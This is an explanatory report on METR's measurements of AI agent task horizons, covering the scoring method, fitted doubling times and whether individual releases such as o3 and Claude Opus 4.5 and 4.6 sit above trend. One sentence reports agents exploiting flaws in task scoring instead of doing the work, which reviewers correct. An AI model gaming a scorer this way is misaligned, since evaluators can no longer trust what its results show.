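# Smooth exponential growth versus release-by-release jumps in measured AI agent task horizons

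## What a task horizon measures and what would count as a jump

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to try next. An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can manage by how long they take people. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the measure and compared models released over six years. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. The horizons of the best models in between lay close to a curve that doubled about every seven months.

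The longest task horizon on record always rises in steps, because it stays flat until a company releases a better model. Whether progress is smooth therefore depends on the size of the steps. If each step is about as large as expected given the time since the last one, the releases fall on a single curve. If some steps are much larger, or if they keep growing, the curve itself has changed. Details of the measurement method can also produce steps.

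### Timing people and running agents

METR's first task set, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each a full day's work. The other 66 came from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) and are single steps that take people between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to measure models from before 2023, which perform very poorly on anything longer.

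One SWAA question lists four file names and asks which one most likely contains a password. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, if possible thirtyfold, by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks (TH1.1) and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced a harder set, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended.

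METR measures how long a task takes by paying people to do it and timing them. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline. Most of these people are contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and computer environment as the agents, and they earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR records their screens. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

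The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, where the ordinary average would be two and a half, so a single very slow person counts for less. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein explained that failed attempts are excluded because they reveal little about a task's difficulty. He said people fail because they get bored, have never used some tool, or are paid in a way that rewards moving on to an easier task. Because fewer than half of the attempts succeed on many of the longest tasks, Kwa and colleagues expected that excluding failures would make their ratings of those tasks too short.

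For tasks with no usable human time, an expert estimates how long the task would take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks in TH1.1 at 29%. Human times are scarcest at the task lengths where the strongest models are now measured. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR places the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns their results, and runs it on each task several times because the same agent may pass once and fail the next time. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task. The standard is now six, according to METR's running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run counts as a pass or a fail, using a cut-off based on human performance if the task yields a partial score. Reviewers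 also look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct those results.

### From pass rates to a horizon

For each agent there is now a pass rate on every task and a human time for every task. Agents pass nearly all of the short tasks and few of the long ones, and METR fits a curve through the decline:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

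Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task, and t is the time the task takes a human. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 1/2. h and β are parameters fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The formula is easier to handle as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

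p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^β equal to 4 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

t = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

If an agent has h = 120 minutes and β = 1, its odds of success on a task are 120 divided by the task's length in minutes. On a one-hour task the odds are 2 to 1, a success rate of 67%. On a 30-minute task they are 4 to 1, so the agent's 80% horizon is 30 minutes. On an eight-hour task they are 1 to 4, a success rate of 20%. If β is 2 and h stays the same, the 80% horizon doubles to an hour, while success on the eight-hour task drops to about 6%. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

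So a new model can leap ahead on one horizon and stand still on the other, and anyone who reports a jump has to say which of the two moved. The 80% figure is also not a second, independent measurement, since both come from the same two-parameter curve. (Other curve shapes fit about as well and give somewhat different horizons.)

The fit uses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, so METR weights each task in inverse proportion to the square root of its family's size to keep large families from dominating. To get a confidence interval, METR randomly samples the families, then the tasks within them, then the runs, and fits the curve again. It repeats this thousands of times. Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's lead author, wrote in a 2026 note for METR that the error bars have usually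 been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. Kwa saw little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour task horizon are how long the task takes a human, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less. Combining separate tasks does not make a longer one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

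An agent with a two-hour horizon can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are nearly all software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and horizons for other kinds of work can be very different. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Even within software, the human times used for comparison come from people new to the project. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained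 it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by someone who already knows the project.

Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that people can hand over to an agent, as Kwa pointed out. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

### Why a straight line means exponential growth

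Charts of time horizons use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from one minute to two equals the distance from four hours to eight. Exponential growth multiplies the horizon by the same ratio every month, so it appears as a straight line. The line's equation is log₂ h = a + b·(release date), where h is the horizon, the slope b is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is 1/b years. If the best horizon goes from 15 minutes to four hours in two years, it has grown sixteenfold, which is four doublings, or one every six months.

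METR fits this line by ordinary least squares, using only frontier releases, the models whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier one. METR does not use release dates to estimate horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian stressed, so the exponential growth is a finding from the data, not an assumption of the method. But they object to reading equal distances on the chart as equal gains, because going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

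The slope is also more certain than the height of any one point. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a great deal in how hard they are for models. If a task set happens to include many that are easy for models, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line but hardly changes its slope. For the same reason, a comparison between two models is somewhat more precise than their separate error bars suggest, but a single release can still land well off the line by chance.

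### Four things that people call a jump

Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months, but in month 12 a new model scores eight hours when the trend line predicts four. The table shows this case under four explanations, alongside a horizon that stays on the trend line for comparison.

| Horizon in hours at month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the line throughout | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
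| Level shift (one extra doubling after month 6) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Slope break (doubling every three months after month 6) | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Superexponential growth (each doubling takes 20% less time than the last) | 1 | 2 | 4.9 | 17 | 148 |
| One noisy point | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

A level shift is a one-time gain, after which growth continues at the old rate from a higher starting point. A training method that helped once and produced no further gains would cause one. On a logarithmic scale, the trends before and after the shift appear as parallel lines with a gap between them. If the shift doubles the horizon, the residual (the ratio of the measured horizon to the old trend's prediction) rises to 2 and stays there. Every later milestone then arrives one doubling time earlier, which is seven months if the horizon doubles every seven months and four if it doubles every four.

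A slope break need not involve a gap. The line bends at some date and then continues straight at a steeper slope, so the residuals keep growing, from 2 at month 12 to 4 at month 18 and 8 at month 24. No single release has to look surprising compared with the one before it. Over a few years, a slope break matters far more than a level shift, but the two can look identical when the first unusual result appears.

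In superexponential growth, each doubling is quicker than the last, so the points bend upwards even on a logarithmic scale, with no single date at which the trend breaks. In the table, the first doubling takes six months, the second 4.8 and the third 3.84. The endless series adds up to only 30 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite horizon. Kwa thinks there is a good argument for something like this. An AI that could do whatever people can do, however long it took them, would have no finite horizon, and a quantity that doubles at a fixed pace never becomes infinite. The argument doesn't establish when the bend should begin. The early part of the curve is also hard to distinguish from a level shift or a slope break. In the table, it passes close to the level shift at month 18 and the slope break at month 24, both times well within the usual error bars. Rein called it "pretty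 sketchy" to fit separate straight lines to 10 or 15 points.

A model may also appear to jump only because the few long tasks in the set happen to suit it, in which case the next releases fall back to the trend line. The rule for choosing frontier releases makes such points more likely to appear on the chart, since a lucky result sets a record and an unlucky one may be left out of the trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is one case that is hard to judge. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, against about five for Opus 4.5, which had come out two and a half months earlier. The horizon had grown by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.3 for a seven-month doubling time. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end is barely above the older model's estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the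 12 hours literally. Only later releases and longer tasks can show which row of the table such a model belongs to.

### Why the difference matters for safety

Gradual growth gives warning of dangerous capabilities. If one arrived at a certain horizon and the horizon doubled every six months, developers would have a year after a model reached a quarter of that level to notice, test and correct course. A fourfold level shift would eliminate that year in one release, and a slope break would shorten this warning and every later one. Rein worries that AI systems will do much of the research that improves AI, and that progress will then outpace the tests and monitoring before a developer realises it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a related condition. According to the summary of the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), one threshold is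 met when the company sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Because this threshold concerns the slope, one remarkable model would not be enough to cross it.

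## The trend lines METR has fitted since 2025

In 2025, METR estimated that the frontier horizon was doubling about every seven months. Its estimate fell to 4.3 months in January 2026 and 3.6 months in November 2026. These estimates cover different spans of years and come from different task sets, so the decline alone doesn't show a steady acceleration. The 4.3-month estimate, for example, covers releases since 2023. In the same announcement, METR estimated 196 days, or about six and a half months, for the whole period since 2019.

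### The 2025 fit

Kwa and colleagues fitted their line to 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to o3 in April 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), or a little under seven months. It therefore grew by a factor of 3.4 a year (2.9 to 4.6). The first and last models alone give a similar doubling time of about 6.3 months, because the horizon rose from two seconds to 110 minutes, or 11.7 doublings, in the 74 months between their releases. The fitted line is slightly less steep than a line through those two points because o3 lies above it.

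The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, nearly the same pace as the 50% horizon. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, the slope of the success curve, so β showed no strong trend over the six years. Models became able to complete longer tasks, but their success rate fell about as gradually with task length as before.

In the trend since 2019, the points for models from before 2023 depend on the SWAA questions, which take people 30 seconds at most, while the later points depend on much longer tasks. If the two kinds of task do not share a scale, the slope could be an artefact of combining them. Kwa and colleagues therefore left out SWAA and fitted only the models from 2023 to 2025. In this fit, the horizon grew about 20% faster than over the full period, and they judged that the two trends agreed. Projected back over four years, a 20% difference in slope changes the estimated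 horizon by a factor of about 2.7, which is small compared with the 3,300-fold increase since 2019. Later fits to recent models have shown a larger difference in the same direction.

The 2025 paper contained two other hints of faster growth. A line fitted to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. o3's time horizon was also further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), a result that held up when Kwa and colleagues changed details of the method, such as how they scored partial successes. They gave little weight to the faster trend because it was based on only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025.

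### Why METR draws an exponential

A line on a logarithmic chart is a choice of curve, and METR compared it with two others, using models released between early 2019 and March 2025. If t is the time since GPT-2, the three curves are:

- linear: h = a + bt, which adds the same number of minutes every year
- exponential: h = a·2^(t/d), which doubles every d months
- hyperbolic: h = c/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date T

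METR reports that the exponential fit much better than either alternative. A rough calculation shows why. Each curve has two free parameters, so two points determine it. The table gives the horizon that each curve, drawn through GPT-2 and o3, implies for the first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

| Curve through GPT-2 and o3 | Implied horizon of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 73 minutes |
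| Exponential | 7 minutes |
| Hyperbolic | 6 seconds |

METR's TH1 estimate for that model was 5.4 minutes, with an interval of 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. Only the exponential curve comes close. The linear curve is far too high in the middle because it spreads the growth evenly over the years, although nearly all of the growth in minutes came at the end. The hyperbolic curve is too low in the middle because, to get from two seconds to 110 minutes, it has to stay almost flat for years and then rise sharply. It would reach infinity less than a day after o3's release.

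METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, but rejected it because the data showed no slowing. Without a visible slowdown, any estimate of the ceiling is mostly guesswork, and small changes in the data shift it a lot.

These comparisons do not rule out superexponential growth milder than the simple hyperbola, which is an extreme case. If each doubling took a few percent less time than the last, the curve would look almost the same as an exponential over this period, and METR did not design its comparison to detect that difference. The comparison also stopped in March 2025, just before most of the releases that suggested a faster trend.

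A good overall fit doesn't show that individual releases stay close to the line. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. Suppose the logarithms of the horizons have a standard deviation of three and a half doublings, and releases typically miss the line by half a doubling, a factor of 1.4. R² is then 1 − 0.5²/3.5², or 98%. When a quantity has grown several thousandfold, a line can fit it very well even if the growth came in noticeable steps.

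### The January 2026 figures

When METR introduced the larger task set TH1.1, it published doubling times for three periods on both the old tasks and the new ones. The table gives them in days, with 95% confidence intervals where METR reported them. The last two columns show the equivalent growth per year.

| Releases since | TH1 | TH1.1 | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
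| 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6× | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 4.6× | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 10× | 17× |

The often-quoted doubling time of 4.3 months is the 130.8 days in the middle row. Some press coverage has attributed it to the wrong chart. Newsroom America, summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, wrote that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but that plot, from 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months.

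For the TH1.1 entry since 2019, METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and combined them with new estimates for later models. It did not run the three older models on the new tasks, partly because they would have needed large changes to the scaffold. The doubling time is the same as before, but the points follow a straight line slightly less well. Both results come from changes in the later models' estimates. Under TH1.1, the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. Lower estimates for 2023 and higher ones for 2025 hardly change the slope of a line running from 2019 to 2025, but they make the trend over the last three years much steeper.

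METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under TH1.1. The doubling time fell by about a fifth, from 165 to 131 days, but this meant 26% more doublings per year and raised yearly growth by half, from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. A modest change in the doubling time therefore greatly changes the horizon predicted a year or two later.

On the old tasks (TH1), growth since 2023 was not clearly faster than over the long run, since the long-run doubling time of 196 days is inside the interval of 129 to 211 days. On the new tasks (TH1.1), the interval ends at 161 days, so 196 is outside it. The evidence for a faster recent trend therefore became much stronger in January 2026 when METR revised its tasks, without any new model. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different trends, and it considers the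 new set better overall. The new estimate of 131 days is within the old interval, but METR noted that this is weaker support than it sounds. The interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the TH1.1 tasks were already in TH1.

### What the start date does to the slope

Within each column of the January table, a later start gives a shorter doubling time. On TH1.1, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half. Switching between the two task sets while keeping the period fixed has a much smaller effect, 21% at most.

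Part of the reason is that the frontier barely moved between March and November 2023. On TH1.1, the March version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November version 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, about six and a half doublings above either of them. Those doublings averaged 151 days each counting from the March version, but 116 days counting from the November version, because the later start leaves out eight months of almost no growth.

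A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out the whole lull and begins with the recovery. That may be the right choice if something changed around then, and companies did change how they trained models when reasoning models first appeared in late 2024. But anyone who picks the starting point after looking at the chart will tend to pick the bottom of a dip, which makes the slope too steep.

A one-time jump can also make growth look faster when the trend is fitted over a short period. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months throughout, apart from one level shift that adds an extra doubling. If the releases are evenly spread and the shift comes in the middle of a period of T years, the fitted slope rises by 1.5/T doublings per year. Over six years that is 0.25, which shortens the fitted doubling time from six months to 5.3. Over two years it is 0.75, which shortens it to 4.4 months. We would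 expect a slope break, superexponential growth or a level shift to produce a shorter doubling time since 2023 or 2024, so the January figures cannot distinguish between them.

Short periods also contain few releases. For n releases spread evenly over T years, the standard error of the slope is roughly

SE = (s/T)·√(12/n)

where s is the typical distance of a release from the line, in doublings. The length of the period matters more than the number of models: halving T doubles the error, while halving n raises it by only about 40%. Take s as half a doubling. Twelve models over 6.2 years give a standard error of about 0.08 doublings per year. For a doubling time of 207 days, a range of two standard errors either way runs from about 6.2 to 7.5 months. Seven models over 15 months, roughly the basis of the faster trend in the 2025 paper, give a standard error of 0.52. Around a doubling time of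 143 days, the same range now runs from a little over three months to about eight. The long-run rate of seven months is inside it.

METR's resampling keeps the list of models the same, so its published intervals do not show how much the slope could change with a few different releases. The interval of 107 to 161 days for releases since 2023 shows how much the slope could change with other tasks. METR gave no interval for the trends since 2024, where one would be most useful.

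METR also had horizons for only 14 models on the new task set, TH1.1 (11 of them frontier releases), compared with 33 on TH1 (17 of them frontier releases). It does not measure every new model, and in May 2026 the recent models without a horizon included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. METR warned readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. With a dozen points, one missing model near either end can visibly change the slope of the trend line.

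Estimates for a single year are even less stable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a LessWrong post by ryan_greenblatt (2025), gave doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer history. Kwa and colleagues, also using METR's tasks, had found a doubling time of 143 days for 2024, which is 42 days shorter than Greenblatt's estimate for that year. Greenblatt thought progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps, even though several companies had finished training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

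The long-run doubling time is more stable than the short-run figures, but it responds slowly to change. Three models from before 2023 keep the slope close to its old value regardless of later results. If the pace really changed in 2024, a line fitted from 2019 would take years to reflect it. The long-run estimate of six and a half months is therefore probably too slow for forecasting the next year, while the estimate of 89 days depends heavily on a few releases.

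### Harder tasks in November 2026

By the spring of 2026, the best models had become too capable for TH1.1 to measure reliably. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. At 4.3 months per doubling, a frontier horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 would pass 16 hours in a little under seven months, so models reached the limit about when the faster trend implied. However, because the tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, they provide poor evidence of how fast the horizon is growing at that point.

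The harder task set, TH2, let METR measure longer time horizons. Kinniment and colleagues reported on November 20, 2026, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

METR's November estimate puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, or 110 days, compared with the long-run figure of seven months. In January, METR had already found doubling times of 109 days on TH1 and 89 days on TH1.1 for releases since 2024. The November estimate confirms, with tasks hard enough to challenge the newest models, that growth in recent years has been much faster than the long-run average. It does not show that growth sped up again during 2026.

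Uncertainty about how long the hardest tasks take people is a bigger problem here than it was in 2025. METR had already estimated most of the long task times in TH1.1 instead of measuring them, and TH2 has even longer tasks. An error confined to the longest tasks changes the slope, unlike one that affects all tasks alike, because only the latest models' horizons depend on those tasks. If the longest tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, the newest horizons are about twice as long as they should be, and the fit includes one doubling that never happened. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside re-analysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation it tried. It could not test for one error that depends on task difficulty. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong.

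The 3.6-month doubling time also applies only to work that a program can score. METR included tasks that depend on judgment, and the results there were weaker. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 did improve at designing evaluations, reaching what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These grades can show improvement, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish.

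One likely reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. It has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer immediately. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to become clear, as in choosing a research direction. If this explanation is right, the faster trend since 2024 may partly reflect what companies can train for directly, and other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

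### One year ahead at three speeds

The three doubling times project very different horizons from the same starting point. After m months at d months per doubling, the horizon has grown by a factor of 2^(m/d). The table starts from the 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours, that Claude Opus 4.5 scored on TH1.1 in November 2025. The last column gives the time until the horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work for a person.

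| Months per doubling | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Months until 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.3× | 17 hours | 57 hours | 35 |
| 4.3 | 6.9× | 37 hours | 255 hours | 21 |
| 3.6 | 10× | 54 hours | 542 hours | 18 |

After one year, projections based on doubling times of 4.3 and 3.6 months differ by a factor of less than 1.5. That is well within the usual error bars on a single model, so a year of releases would hardly be enough to tell the two rates apart. Projections based on seven and 3.6 months differ threefold after one year and more than ninefold after two. It should therefore be fairly easy to see whether the old long-run trend still holds, but much harder to see whether the new one is getting faster.

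By November 2026 that year had passed. The 27 hours that METR reported is above the 17 hours projected from a seven-month doubling time but below the 37 hours projected from a 4.3-month one. Taken at face value, going from 5.3 hours to 27 in a year means a doubling about every five months, slower than METR's estimate of 3.6 months. But the two horizons were measured on different task sets, and a model can have a shorter horizon on TH2 than on TH1.1 simply because the new tasks are harder for AI at the same human length. The starting point is also uncertain, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Reaching 27 hours from the lower end would mean a doubling every 3.7 months, and from the upper end one every ten months.

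## How far single model releases sit from the trend line

METR's trend line since 2023 gives an expected horizon for a model released on any given date. Between March 2023 and December 2025, 13 models set a record on the TH1.1 tasks, and 11 of them landed within a factor of 1.6 of the line. The exceptions were two early OpenAI models: GPT-4, at 2.6 times the line's value, and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, at less than half of it. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview were both at about twice the line or more, but their horizons are very uncertain because they were so near the limit of what the tasks can measure.

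### The steps in a smooth trend

Imagine that AI capability grows perfectly smoothly and that companies turn it into a new model every few months. Each new model then raises the record by a factor of

2^(gap ÷ doubling time)

where the gap is the time since the last record. The table gives this factor for three doubling times.

| Time since the last record | 7 months per doubling | 4.3 months | 3.6 months |
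|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10× | 1.17× | 1.21× |
| 3 months | 1.35× | 1.62× | 1.78× |
| 6 months | 1.81× | 2.63× | 3.17× |

A model that beats a three-month-old record by 78% is on trend if task horizons double every 3.6 months, but far above trend if they double every seven months. People who disagree about whether a release was a jump may therefore agree about the model's measured horizon but assume different doubling times.

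When two models are released close together, the difference between their horizons is a poor measure of how fast the field is advancing. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. Opus 4.5 had a 35% longer horizon on TH1.1, while smooth growth would have added 3% in six days. The two companies had been working in parallel for months, so the gap reflects a difference between their models rather than six days of progress. Measuring each model's distance from the trend line avoids this problem.

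### Thirteen records, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

All horizons in the next table are TH1.1 estimates from before March 2026, when METR corrected a fitting mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The trend line is a least-squares fit to the 11 record-setting models that METR had measured by January 2026. It doubles every 130 days, close to METR's own figure of 131. METR measured Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 a few days later, so the fit excludes them. The intervals come from METR's January announcement, which covered only some of the models.

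| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval | Trend line (minutes) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 | 4.7 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 | – | 13 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 11 | – | 16 | 0.70 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 19 | – | 25 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | Oct 2024 | 20 | – | 30 | 0.66 |
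| o1 | Dec 2024 | 38 | – | 38 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 59 | 1.0 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 121 | 74–201 | 78 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 141 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 237 | – | 244 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 252 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 394 | – | 276 | 1.4 |

A typical model in the fit is above or below the trend line by a factor of about 1.6, which is two thirds of a doubling, or nearly three months of progress at this rate of growth. This gap is small compared with the roughly hundredfold growth in the horizon over the period the fit covers, but large compared with most of the steps between one record and the next.

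The residuals also have a pattern. They start high, stay below 1 from late 2023 to the end of 2024, and are mostly above 1 from o3 onwards. Independent errors would cross 1 more often. Fitting a straight line to growth that bends upwards produces this pattern, although the pattern here depends a good deal on GPT-4, which alone accounts for about 40% of the squared error.

GPT-4 is also the best early candidate for a jump. On the older TH1 tasks, which METR ran on models from before 2023, the record rose from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in about a year. That is a ninefold increase, compared with the 3.3-fold increase expected from a seven-month doubling time. No later release has exceeded its expected increase by as much. Progress then slowed in 2023, and by May 2024 the frontier had fallen behind the trend line. A forecast based only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have been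 far too high for the following year. The jump may be partly an artefact, because 36 seconds falls in the gap between METR's very short SWAA questions and its longer tasks, where a difference between the two kinds of task would show up as a step.

Since then, no model with a listed interval has been clearly off the trend line. o3 comes closest, because the line predicted a horizon of 78 minutes, just above the lower end of o3's interval at 74 minutes. o3 also doubled the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 51 days, while the trend line predicted a rise of 1.3 times.

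### Claude Opus 4.5: one horizon up, the other down

In December 2025, METR announced a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, still measured on the TH1 tasks. The previous best was 2 hours 53 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released only five days before Opus 4.5. But the 80% horizon fell from 32 minutes for Codex-Max to 27 minutes for Opus 4.5.

Two horizons are enough to recover the slope of each success curve. Rearranging the formula for the 80% horizon gives

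β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

and from β and the 50% horizon follows the predicted success rate at any task length.

| On TH1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 289 minutes | 173 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 27 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Ratio of the two | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| β | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Predicted success, 10-minute task | 88% | 91% |
| Predicted success, 49-minute task | 74% | 74% |
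| Predicted success, 8-hour task | 43% | 30% |

The two fitted curves cross at about 49 minutes. Codex-Max is slightly ahead on shorter tasks, and Opus 4.5 is ahead by a growing margin on longer ones. The curves therefore differ mainly in slope. If Opus 4.5 had kept its 80% horizon of 27 minutes but had the same slope (β) as Codex-Max, its 50% horizon would have been 146 minutes, which would not have looked like a jump.

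METR attributed the flat curve to Opus 4.5 doing unusually well on long tasks. It passed about half of the tasks that take people between four and 16 hours, but only about a quarter of those between two and four hours. A logistic curve can't fall and then rise again, so the best fit to these results has a shallow slope. Kwa pointed out in the note for METR that a model's 80% horizon can drop when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails, because the whole curve tilts. Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explained that a 90% pass rate on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9% is enough to flatten the fit, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one.

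The drop from 32 to 27 minutes is therefore poor evidence that Opus 4.5 was less reliable, and the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes is poor evidence of a jump. METR's interval for that estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said at the time that the upper end was so high because the task set lacked long tasks, and that it would be surprised if the true horizon were above 20 hours. Kwa did not know whether the true value was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5.

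A month later, the larger task set resolved most of the puzzle. On TH1.1, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, against 237 for Codex-Max, and an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, against 41, so it was now level or ahead on both. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon far more than Opus 4.5's, so the gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 shrank from 2.1 times to 1.5 times. Those releases were three and a half months apart, and a 131-day doubling time gives 1.8 times over that gap. By the end of January, the apparent jump of December 2025 was therefore slightly below trend, although the model had not changed.

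### Claude Opus 4.6: twelve hours, or perhaps six

The next candidate for a jump above the trend was Opus 4.6 in February 2026, whose 12-hour horizon was 2.4 times that of Opus 4.5. Over the two and a half months between the two releases, smooth growth would have multiplied the horizon by 1.50 if it doubled every 4.3 months, or by 1.62 if it doubled every 3.6 months. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 1.5 times what even the faster rate would have produced, which puts it roughly as far above the trend as o3 had been ten months earlier.

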